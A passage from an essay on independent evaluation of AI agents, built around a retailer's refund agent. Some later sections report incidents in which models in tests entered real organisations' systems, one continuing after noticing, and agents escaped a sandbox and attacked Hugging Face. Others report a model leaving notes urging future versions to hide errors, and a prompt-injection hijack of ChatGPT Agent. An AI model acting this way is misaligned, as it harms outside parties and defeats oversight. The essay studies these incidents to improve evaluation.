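An evaluator's independence matters most when a firm compares agents. Suppose the grader runs on the same model as the vendor's agent. It passes 98% of good results from any agent, but it passes 60% of bad results from the vendor's agent and only 40% of bad results from a rival agent.

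| | True success rate | Bad results the grader passes | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's agent | 86.5% | 60% | 92.9% |
| Rival agent | 89.4% | 40% | 91.9% |

The retailer would buy the worse agent. Correcting for the grader's mistakes would rank the agents correctly, but only if clerks had checked the grader on each agent separately. A grader from another company should reduce the bias, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest it would not remove the shared errors. Programs that check amounts and accounts don't have this problem.

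### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how pay and appointment affect a checker's findings comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute must send the regulator a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try another system. They enrolled 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and put about half, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The new rules made four changes:

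1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, about $900. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than an honest audit was likely to cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

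The researchers also arranged repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures for these particles were just below the limit, which suggests that many were invented. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant had complied.

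The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the plants that polluted the most.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so a switch to more honest auditors does not explain the change. The old system had safeguards that looked sensible. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

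The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that they work best together. Repeat measurements would do little if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win business. Higher pay alone would not stop an auditor from taking money on the side. Weaker, non-experimental evidence supports two of the changes. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules.

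A testing company that a vendor hires to vouch for its agent is in nearly the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old rules. An in-house evaluator is less like those auditors, because a salaried employee doesn't compete for each job on price and is more likely to judge borderline cases leniently than to invent a result. But if the head of customer service picks the evaluator, pays for the test and can choose someone else next time, she has much the same power over the evaluator as the plants had over their auditors.

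The repeat measurements are the easiest part to copy. A clerk from another team could judge 80 of the 400 cases again without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. If the evaluator had wrongly passed 5% of the cases, the chance that the sample would include none of these errors is about 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. The retailer can also compare the evaluator's forecast with the agent's record after launch. Any bonus should reward accurate forecasts, because a bonus for each fault found would encourage false alarms and a bonus for launching on time would encourage overlooking faults.

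Griffin and Tang (2011), a study that Duflo and colleagues cite, comes closer to the retailer's situation because it compares two teams at the same company, a credit rating agency. They both assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that employees of one firm can be independent enough to be useful. But the agency did not assign staff to the teams at random, so other differences between the teams might explain part of the gap.

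### Boeing's certifying employees

Boeing is a better case for studying pressure from colleagues. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf, for example by inspecting aircraft and issuing airworthiness certificates. They work in designated units, but Boeing still employs them.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people within five months, and regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) reported that the main congressional inquiry blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee documented several cases in which employees with delegated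 authority failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. One of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them to the FAA, and the concerns didn't lead to adequate design changes.

The FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties, alleging that employees in two of the Boeing units had reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that Boeing managers from outside the units had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general noted two letters of investigation the FAA had sent Boeing about possible undue pressure, one in June 2019 and one in March 2020.

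The problem came back in a later case covering September 2023 to February 2024. The FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The aircraft did not meet the applicable standards, according to AVweb's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*. Boeing paid the full penalty in January 2026, though most of the violations it covered concerned quality control.

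These inquiries are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. The committee's majority staff wrote its report after a disaster, and the first set of FAA findings consisted of allegations. None of the inquiries had a comparison group or showed how often employees gave in to pressure. But they make it hard to argue that professional pride and a legal duty are enough to keep colleagues from interfering.

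Boeing's certifying employees were checking their own employer's product, so in that respect they resemble a vendor's testers more than the retailer's evaluator. The retailer as a whole gains if its evaluator finds a fault before launch, and only the sponsors are embarrassed. But the retailer's evaluator could face similar pressure. In the later case, it came from a colleague with a delivery date to meet, and the head of customer service is in the same position in November. Boeing's employees could also report to an outside regulator. The retailer's evaluator has nobody outside the firm, so the retailer needs to name someone inside it, such as the finance director, whom the evaluator can approach without the project's permission.

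### The case for staying close

Many practitioners would object that this puts too much weight on organisational structure. According to SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". Regulators have watched banks validate models for decades, so their view should be taken seriously. A firm can easily create a separate evaluation department that knows nothing about refunds, runs a standard set of tests and approves everything. An evaluator on the project team who reads 400 trajectories carefully would be far more useful.

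Evaluators who are further from the developers also know less about the system and take longer to report problems. IEEE says a developer's own staff already know the system, and that this benefit sometimes outweighs the loss of objectivity. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the further its checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. Suppose the live refund agent starts to pay twice on 2% of requests. An evaluator who sits beside the project team might mention this the same afternoon. If a separate department raised it at a fortnightly meeting, the agent could make about 370 double payments in the meantime, which would cost $22,000 at $60 each.

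Sometimes only a party with an interest in the result has the data for a good evaluation. Lin and colleagues give the example of a study that compared crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The study needed Waymo's mileage records because public crash reports don't record how far the cars drove. Lin and colleagues would not reject such work just because the operator took part, but they ask for open methods and, where feasible, for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

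The regulators still value independence. Their guidance makes it part of effective challenge and warns of conflicts of interest when model builders and validators have different incentives. It treats structure as a means to an objective review. Bank examiners may also ask to see the work later, which gives even a badly placed validator some reason to be careful. Nobody will examine the retailer's refund tests unless the retailer arranges it, so the retailer has more reason than a bank to worry about who controls the evaluator.

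### The kinds of independence that matter most

The evidence is strongest for preventing people who want a particular result from controlling the evaluator's appointment, pay and report. The Gujarat trial supports this for appointment and pay, at least in combination with repeat checks. The Boeing findings support it for the report, though less firmly. Both suggest that formal rules are not enough, since Gujarat's auditors and Boeing's certifying employees already worked under rules meant to keep them honest. A retailer that can add only one rule should probably require a second person to re-judge a sample of the evaluator's cases, because this costs little and reveals bias whatever its source.

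The evidence for technical independence comes mostly from experience. NASA's software handbook reports that the agency's independent checking program found problems in major projects such as the Shuttle well into operations, even though its best engineers had worked on them. The Air Force told the National Research Council that its independent checkers had found errors others would have overlooked, and that the presence of a capable team encouraged developers to take more care. These accounts are plausible, but they come from organisations that run or pay for such checks, and they include no comparison with projects that went without. For AI graders, the measurements of shared errors are firmer evidence. In both cases, evaluators can usually protect technical independence without a separate office, by not testing their own instructions and by checking borrowed tools and graders against known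 errors.

IEEE's integrated arrangement would therefore suit the retailer. Under it, the checkers work alongside the project team, but someone outside the project controls their work and budget. The evaluator can sit with the refund team, learn from the clerks and report faults the same day, as long as the head of customer service can't cut the evaluation budget, edit the report or replace the evaluator.

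The fifth premise is right about control, but it is too strong if it means that the evaluator must keep a distance from the vendor and the project. It also doesn't favour the retailer's own staff. If the head of customer service hires and pays a testing company and can drop it next year, the company would be independent of the vendor but not of her.

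## How firms organise in-house evaluation

Few firms seem to have an evaluator with that much protection, and many have no systematic tests. *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed account of current practice. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had one in service or in a pilot.

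Of the 20 teams, 15 had no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of an agent and the team compares the results. All of these methods use live cases, so a team learns that a version is worse only after some customers have used it. The other five teams built their own benchmark sets, four of them from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

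Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as staff or ordinary software, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. Some interviewed teams found the comparison difficult because the old process involved both people and several programs. The retailer can compare more easily because it can give the same refund requests to its clerks.

Most teams depended on people to catch mistakes. In 74% of cases, experts, operators or users checked the agent's output, though only 31 people answered this question, so the true share could be between 57% and 86%. Such checks are often part of the service itself, as when a clerk approves refunds above $200. They stop individual errors, but the firm won't learn how often its agent is wrong unless somebody records the corrections.

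Most respondents build agents, so the study's findings apply better to the refund vendor than to the retailer. One interviewed team considered a standard benchmark infeasible because its clients' tools differed so much, and a buyer could hardly expect a useful score from that team. The sample also over-represents the researchers' own contacts, and practice may have improved since 2025.

Firms appear to be starting to assign people to this work. CIO's *New IT roles emerge to tackle AI evaluation* (2026) reports that Google places its evaluators with the teams that build its agents. Other companies form task forces inside their IT departments, or bring together data, security and compliance staff they already employ. Noe Ramos of Agiloft, a software company, says evaluation is emerging more as a capability than as a formal job title. The article relies on three executives and gives no count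 of firms, so it shows how companies might organise the work but not how many do.

### Four arrangements

A firm that wants to test its agents can choose among at least four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Speed | Knowledge of the work | Independence from the project | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing as a side task of the project team | Same day, if nobody is busy | High | Very low | Lowest |
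| An evaluator in each team | Same day | High | Low, unless someone else controls pay and reports | About one salary per agent |
| A central evaluation group | Days or weeks | Lower, so it needs help from the clerks | Good | A few shared salaries |
| A central group that internal audit reviews | As above, with audit reviews later | As above | Best | A few shared salaries and some auditors' time |

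The most common arrangement is probably for developers to test agents alongside their other work, as they did at 70.4% of the companies in the AlphaEval survey. This may be good enough for an agent that only drafts replies for a clerk. It can cause problems for an agent that sends payments to customers, because the same engineers must finish the connection to the payment system and test it at the same time.

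Cost starts to matter when a firm has several agents. Suppose a retailer uses eight, each in a different team, and an evaluator costs $120,000 a year. An evaluator in each team would cost $960,000 a year, while a central group of three would cost $360,000 and could build one simulated payment system for all the teams. But if four vendors update their agents in the same week, some teams will have to wait for an evaluation.

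The retailer can combine the two by having the central group employ the evaluators and seat them with the teams whose agents pose the most risk. This is IEEE's integrated arrangement. Evaluators who stay for years may come to see the agent as their own, so the group could move them every year or two, though it would lose some knowledge each time.

### The three lines model

Companies often divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, revised in July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, summarises it as follows:

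- The first line is the managers and staff who run an activity and own its risks.
- The second line is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them.
- The third line is internal audit, which examines the whole arrangement and reports to the board, without making management's decisions.

At the retailer, the head of customer service, her project team and the clerks are in the first line, and a central evaluator belongs in the second. An evaluator who also writes the agent's instructions would be in both, and the revised model may not help much with such cases. GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* relays the criticism that the model leaves unclear where functions such as quality assurance belong, because many of them have both operational and advisory roles.

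If the retailer had its internal auditors run the tests because they already report to the board, nobody independent would be left to check the tests. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a head of audit who takes on second-line work needs safeguards to protect the audit function's independence. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) questions whether safeguards remove every worry about auditors reviewing their own work. The point is sound, though Protecht sells software to risk departments, which compete with auditors for this work.

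The auditors also don't need to repeat the evaluator's work. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) stresses that independence does not mean complete isolation, and quotes a standard that requires heads of audit to consider relying on other people's checks. At the retailer, an auditor could pick two releases a year, confirm that the pass mark predates the results, count the cases to see whether any are missing, and compare the evaluator's draft with the final report. That might take a week. A retailer without internal auditors could ask a director who had no part in the purchase to do the same.

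### Who builds the tests and who writes them

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing evaluation work for its own products. The company's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that it worked best to have dedicated teams own the test infrastructure while domain experts and product teams write most of the test cases and run the tests themselves.

Half of this advice suits the retailer very well. It needs both clerks, who know how customers describe a chipped vase, and central engineers, who can build a copy of the payment system, because neither can do the other's part. Anthropic also suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. This is plenty for practice runs, where the agent's faults are usually large and obvious, but far too few for an acceptance test.

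Anthropic's product teams run tests mainly to improve something they are building, and they lose nothing by finding a fault early. The retailer's project team wants permission to launch, so the evaluator should keep the acceptance cases and run them itself. The project team can run the practice cases as often as it likes.

Someone also has to maintain the tests, because a faulty test can lead a firm to reject a good agent. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research results. An Anthropic researcher then found vague tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. If nobody checked its tests, the retailer could lose months of savings to a similar mistake.

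### A working charter

A firm needs to write down its evaluator's powers before the first disagreement. A page or two is enough if it states who chooses the tests, who can delay or stop a release, what happens when a manager overrules a finding, who hears appeals, and how the firm protects its evaluators.

The evaluator should choose the acceptance tests. Clerks, fraud staff, the vendor and the head of customer service can all propose cases, and the evaluator records the reason for leaving any out. If fraud staff write most of the cases, an agent that refuses nearly everyone will score well. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search and had to test both questions Claude should look up and questions it should answer from memory.

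People disagree about whether an evaluator should be able to stop a release. Maksim Hodar, head of IT at the software firm Innowise, told CIO that the evaluation team "still gives the green light". Supporters of this power argue that managers with a deadline will ignore advice, while opponents argue that evaluators will tend to say no because they get blamed for failures but not for delays. The three lines model also leaves the decision with the managers who are responsible for the risk.

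A general veto would be a mistake. Suppose the agent makes a double payment in three of 300 test cases with slow confirmations, and the pass mark allowed none. Slow confirmations affect 800 refunds a month, so the retailer should expect about eight double payments a month, costing $480. The cheaper agent in the earlier cost comparison saved $3.05 a request, or $122,000 a month, so a two-week delay to fix the fault would cost about $56,000. The firm would be right to launch the agent even though the evaluator correctly failed it.

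The charter could therefore let the evaluator delay any release for up to two weeks, and only the finance director could end the delay sooner. If the agent makes an error the firm has called intolerable, such as paying a stranger, it should stay out of service until it passes a new test, and only the board should be able to change that rule. After launch, the evaluator also needs the power to switch the agent off immediately in an emergency and explain the decision later.

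When the finance director overrules a finding, a short record keeps everyone honest:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Three double payments in 300 cases with slow confirmations; pass mark zero |
| Expected effect | About eight a month, and probably no more than 21 |
| Decision | Launch; finance director |
| Reason | Expected loss of $480 a month against savings of $122,000 |
| Condition | A clerk gets an alert whenever an order receives a second refund |
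| Review | After one month, or at the 22nd double payment |

The evaluator writes the finding and the finance director writes the reason, and neither can edit the other's part. The record includes a forecast, so the retailer can later see who was right. The board should receive a list of these decisions every quarter. One a year is normal, but ten would suggest that the pass marks are wrong or that nobody takes the tests seriously.

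The head of customer service and the vendor should be able to appeal if they think a test is broken, and the CORE-Bench example shows that they will sometimes be right. The finance director can settle this within a few days by asking two clerks from another team to judge the disputed cases. If the evaluator objects to the finance director's own decision, the appeal should go to the chair of the board's audit committee. The release can go ahead in the meantime unless it involves an intolerable error.

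The evaluator needs job security as well as a reporting line outside the project, so the audit committee's chair should have to approve any decision to dismiss the evaluator or cut the test budget. Evaluators also need protection from unfair blame. A clean test doesn't rule out rare errors, so an evaluator who reported the test's limits has not failed if the agent later makes a double payment. If the retailer punishes the evaluator anyway, the next one will reject every agent.

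### Contract terms

None of this works if the vendor can refuse access. The retailer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the evaluator should see the contract at that stage. The main terms would be these:

| Term | What to ask for | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every tool call and its result, with the agent's version, kept for 13 months | Finding causes, and comparing one December with the next |
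| Test environment | The same version, instructions and settings as the live service, with no live payments | Tests whose results apply to the real agent |
| Notice of changes | Six weeks' notice of a new model, instructions or tools, except for urgent security fixes | A full acceptance test before the change |
| Fixed versions | Use of the tested version until the next one has passed, within an agreed limit | A stable agent through the busy season |
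| Right to test and report | Freedom to run hostile tests and to show results to auditors, regulators and outside evaluators | Findings that the vendor can't suppress |

Pan and colleagues' interviews support the terms on changes and versions. Teams said that a newer model can break an agent whose instructions and tests suit the old one, and some therefore ran old models alongside new ones.

Mayer Brown suggests that banks use terms that state the agent's limits precisely enough to test, including the exact point at which the agent must stop and ask a person. A limit such as "refunds of up to $200 per order, counting earlier refunds" can be tested, unlike "small refunds". For higher-risk uses, Mayer Brown also suggests that vendors report every action outside those limits, even if only serious ones entitle the buyer to compensation. The evaluator would then hear about near misses.

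Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these terms. Full logs can reveal instructions that a competitor would like to copy, and each old version costs money to run. The retailer can accept logs without the vendor's private instructions, as long as the tool calls and results are complete, and can agree to give up an old version after, say, six months. A small shop may get none of these terms, but it can still choose a vendor that offers logs as standard, or limit the agent's permissions enough that the missing terms don't matter much.

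### The refund agent from purchase to withdrawal

Suppose the retailer starts looking for an agent in January. The head of customer service writes down what the agent may do, and the evaluator reads the failures from each vendor's own tests. The retailer signs in March. In April and May the project team runs practice cases, finds that the agent pays twice when confirmations are slow, and sends the trajectories to the vendor for a fix. The evaluator runs the acceptance test in June and spends July on shadow running.

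In August the agent goes live with 5% of requests, or 2,000 a month, and a limit of $50. Several of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed began with their own employees, who could easily report errors. The retailer could also start with its staff's purchases. Clerks again judge 200 closed cases a week, more than 40% of the total at this stage.

If the results match the forecast, the retailer raises the share to 25% in September and to 100% in October. It decides separately when to raise the limit to $200, because two months of good results on $40 refunds are weak evidence of how the agent will handle $180 refunds, which attract more fraud and more often involve several items. The evaluator tests a new batch of expensive cases before the limit rises, and clerks check a larger sample of expensive refunds afterwards. From mid-November to early January, nobody changes anything except to fix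 a serious fault.

In March the vendor moves the agent to a new model. The new version passes the acceptance test, but two weeks after its full release the weekly samples show that wrongful refusals have risen from 3.5% to 8.5%. The retailer switches back to the old version, as the contract allows. By then about 900 more customers than usual have been wrongly refused refunds, so clerks have to use the logs to reread every refusal from that fortnight and pay the customers they find were owed a refund.

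Suppose the vendor can't fix the fault and plans to retire the old version in September. The retailer then has to withdraw the agent, which is hard if it has too few clerks to take over. If a clerk needs eight minutes per request, 40,000 requests a month take about 32 full-time clerks. A retailer that has kept only ten can handle about 12,500, and the rest would pile up. It may have to leave simple returns with the agent while it hires people or tests a replacement. A firm that wants to be able to switch its agent off needs to keep enough staff or have another service ready. The evaluator should check this plan every year along with the agent.

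After the last case, the IT department removes the agent's access to orders and payments, and the retailer copies the logs before the contract ends. The retailer can reuse the old test cases, along with some new ones, to choose the next agent.

### Safeguards for the tests themselves

Testing can also harm people outside the firm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company searched the records of 141,006 runs of its cyber-security tests and found six in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. The instructions had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that supplied the environment, the model had internet access without either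 company knowing.

In a similar case, Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, also with Irregular, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The tests used a fictional company whose name matched a real internet domain, and some environments had internet access by mistake. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* mentions similar incidents during tests of models from Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's case differed because its agents broke out of an environment meant to be sealed.

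Google said that its model stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real, and that it did no damage. Of the Anthropic models involved, the oldest continued after recognising that it had reached a real system, while the newest stopped. Evaluators therefore can't count on an agent to notice that a test has gone wrong and stop. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that interpretation, but the test environment needs the same repairs either way.

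After Anthropic's disclosure, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* said that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was no longer hypothetical, though they did not establish an industry pattern. The danger is much smaller for the retailer, because a refund agent is not asked to break into systems, but a test copy with a working email connection could tell 400 real customers that their refunds are on the way.

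Most of the precautions take little effort. Before each round of tests, someone in IT other than the evaluator should try to reach the payment system, the email server and the internet from inside the test copy, to confirm that none of them can be reached. The agent's instructions should state which systems it may use, but telling the agent it has no internet access doesn't block that access. The evaluator should check that invented customers don't have real people's email addresses. If an outside company supplies part of the environment, the contract should specify who checks each connection. The test copy needs the same security as the live system, particularly if it contains customers' records.

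During a test, someone should watch the agent's connections and be able to stop the run. Afterwards, a program should search all the network records, since a random sample would probably have missed Anthropic's six bad runs. The evaluator can't rely on complaints to reveal problems, since the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The charter should name the person responsible for notifying anyone affected by a test. Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying the incidents.

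## What outside evaluators can supply, and which firms need their own

The retailer could hand much of this work to outside evaluators but, according to the sixth premise, not all of it. Whether that premise is true depends on what the available evaluators examine and who pays them.

| Outside evaluator | What it examines | Who pays | Use to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired testing or assurance firm | Whatever the client asks | The vendor or the retailer | Acceptance tests, security tests |
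| Licensed verification body | Whether an AI company meets set safety criteria | Not settled, probably the AI company | Ruling out careless suppliers |
| Test centre shared by a trade | Faults that members have in common | The members | Tests of an agent on common shop software |
| Government institute | Dangerous abilities and security flaws | Taxpayers | Fixes that reach every user of a product |
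| Evaluator inside an AI laboratory | Training, internal use and safeguards | The laboratory, or the evaluator's donors | Almost none for refunds |

A hired firm is the closest substitute for an in-house evaluator. CNBC (2026) describes a field of small organisations, mostly nonprofits, and a few large firms such as Accenture. Vals AI, which builds tests of industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. A retailer that hires such a company can choose the questions and supply the cases. If the vendor hires it instead, the vendor chooses the questions, and the evaluator has an interest in keeping the vendor as a client.

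Licensed verification bodies are mostly still a proposal. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, suggested in 2025 that governments license independent organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, includes the idea. California's governor signed two related bills in September 2026, one establishing a framework for these bodies and the other a state register of AI auditors. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the laboratories for income and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

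A licence alone may not prevent this. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest pollution auditors, but false readings were common. The licensing schemes would probably work better if they copied the Gujarat trial's random assignment and repeat measurements. Even then, a body that checks an AI company's safety would have no reason to read the retailer's returns policy.

A shared test centre would suit retailers that use the same agent with the same shop software. If a hundred retailers split the cost of a thorough $60,000 test, each would pay $600. The centre could check for double payments after every update, and a vendor would find it harder to refuse logs to a hundred customers than to one. But its staff wouldn't know that one member always refunds chipped glassware without asking for a photograph, and members may not want to share their fraud cases with competitors.

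Government institutes can find faults that few buyers would. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, attacked ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with text that hijacked the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. A retailer's evaluator would be very unlikely to find such an attack, and customers would waste money if each looked for it separately.

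### The pledge to put evaluators inside laboratories

The evaluators who get the most attention work inside AI laboratories. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risks from agents the companies used themselves.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan starts with evaluators inside each leading company. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and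 limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

Amodei committed Anthropic to giving the evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" without waiting for anyone else, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). The Guardian's *We must slow the pace* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

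Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on what such evaluators need. It asks for at least the following:

- Independence: the laboratory does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
- Variety: each laboratory admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
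- Openness: evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited redactions, and can speak to the company's board.
- Protection: the laboratory does not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding survives such conclusions.
- Access: evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff candidly and alone.

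Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that a developer make specific claims about safety and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. The retailer's evaluator would test claims about refunds in much the same way. Apollo warns that the exercise may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

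### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
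| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; nothing published about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

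The terms fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends, can refuse its requests for more access, and can ask it to redact non-public information. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees point out what outsiders have missed.

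OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives it credit for choosing credible partners when nobody forced it to, while agreeing that the programme doesn't meet the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It argues that a truly independent inquiry would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

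The critics are right about the pledge, but restricted access can still be useful if readers know about the restrictions. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo just because they look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declined. So the public will learn that some evidence is missing, but not whether it was reassuring.

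Time may be as serious a limit as access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Apollo's four months should let its staff read far more themselves.

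### Disputes over money and staff

Under its first arrangement, Anthropic is admitting staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and paying for their work directly. In the long term, Anthropic thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reports. A flat fee would not break AI Evaluator Forum's rule against payment that depends on findings. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an evaluator would lose business after an unfavourable report. Laboratories do not yet have a central pool like the one in the Gujarat trial.

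Evaluators with enough funding of their own can decline the laboratory's money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Transluce is also working unpaid, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

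In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Whatever the reason for the firings, an employee who fears losing a job is unlikely to be candid with an evaluator. In its letter, AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

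### What a clean report from a laboratory tells a retailer

If Apollo found no sign that OpenAI's models work against the company, the retailer would have slightly more reason to trust an agent built on one of them, but it still would not know whether the agent pays twice when the payment system is slow. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn that results at one level may not carry over to another, and that an agent may do well in a laboratory but struggle in a particular use. They also see a critical lack of evidence from real settings, and firms that use agents could help supply that evidence. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists wider outside tests of GPT-5, but these covered matters such as long periods of independent work, deception, laboratory planning in biology and cyberattacks, which are unlike handling customer returns.

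The retailer can't do the laboratory evaluators' work either. A model might learn during training to hide its mistakes, or cause harm while only the laboratory's staff are using it. According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. To investigate behaviour like this, an evaluator needs training records, rewards and intermediate versions of the model, but the retailer has only the finished agent.

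Even a skilled outside evaluator may find problems too late if it sees only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Apollo hopes to be hired for more of this work, but its argument is sound, because testing a released model can't prevent harm that happened before the release. In-house evaluation at a deploying firm starts even later, so it can't replace oversight of the laboratories.

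### Why most firms should not hire an evaluator

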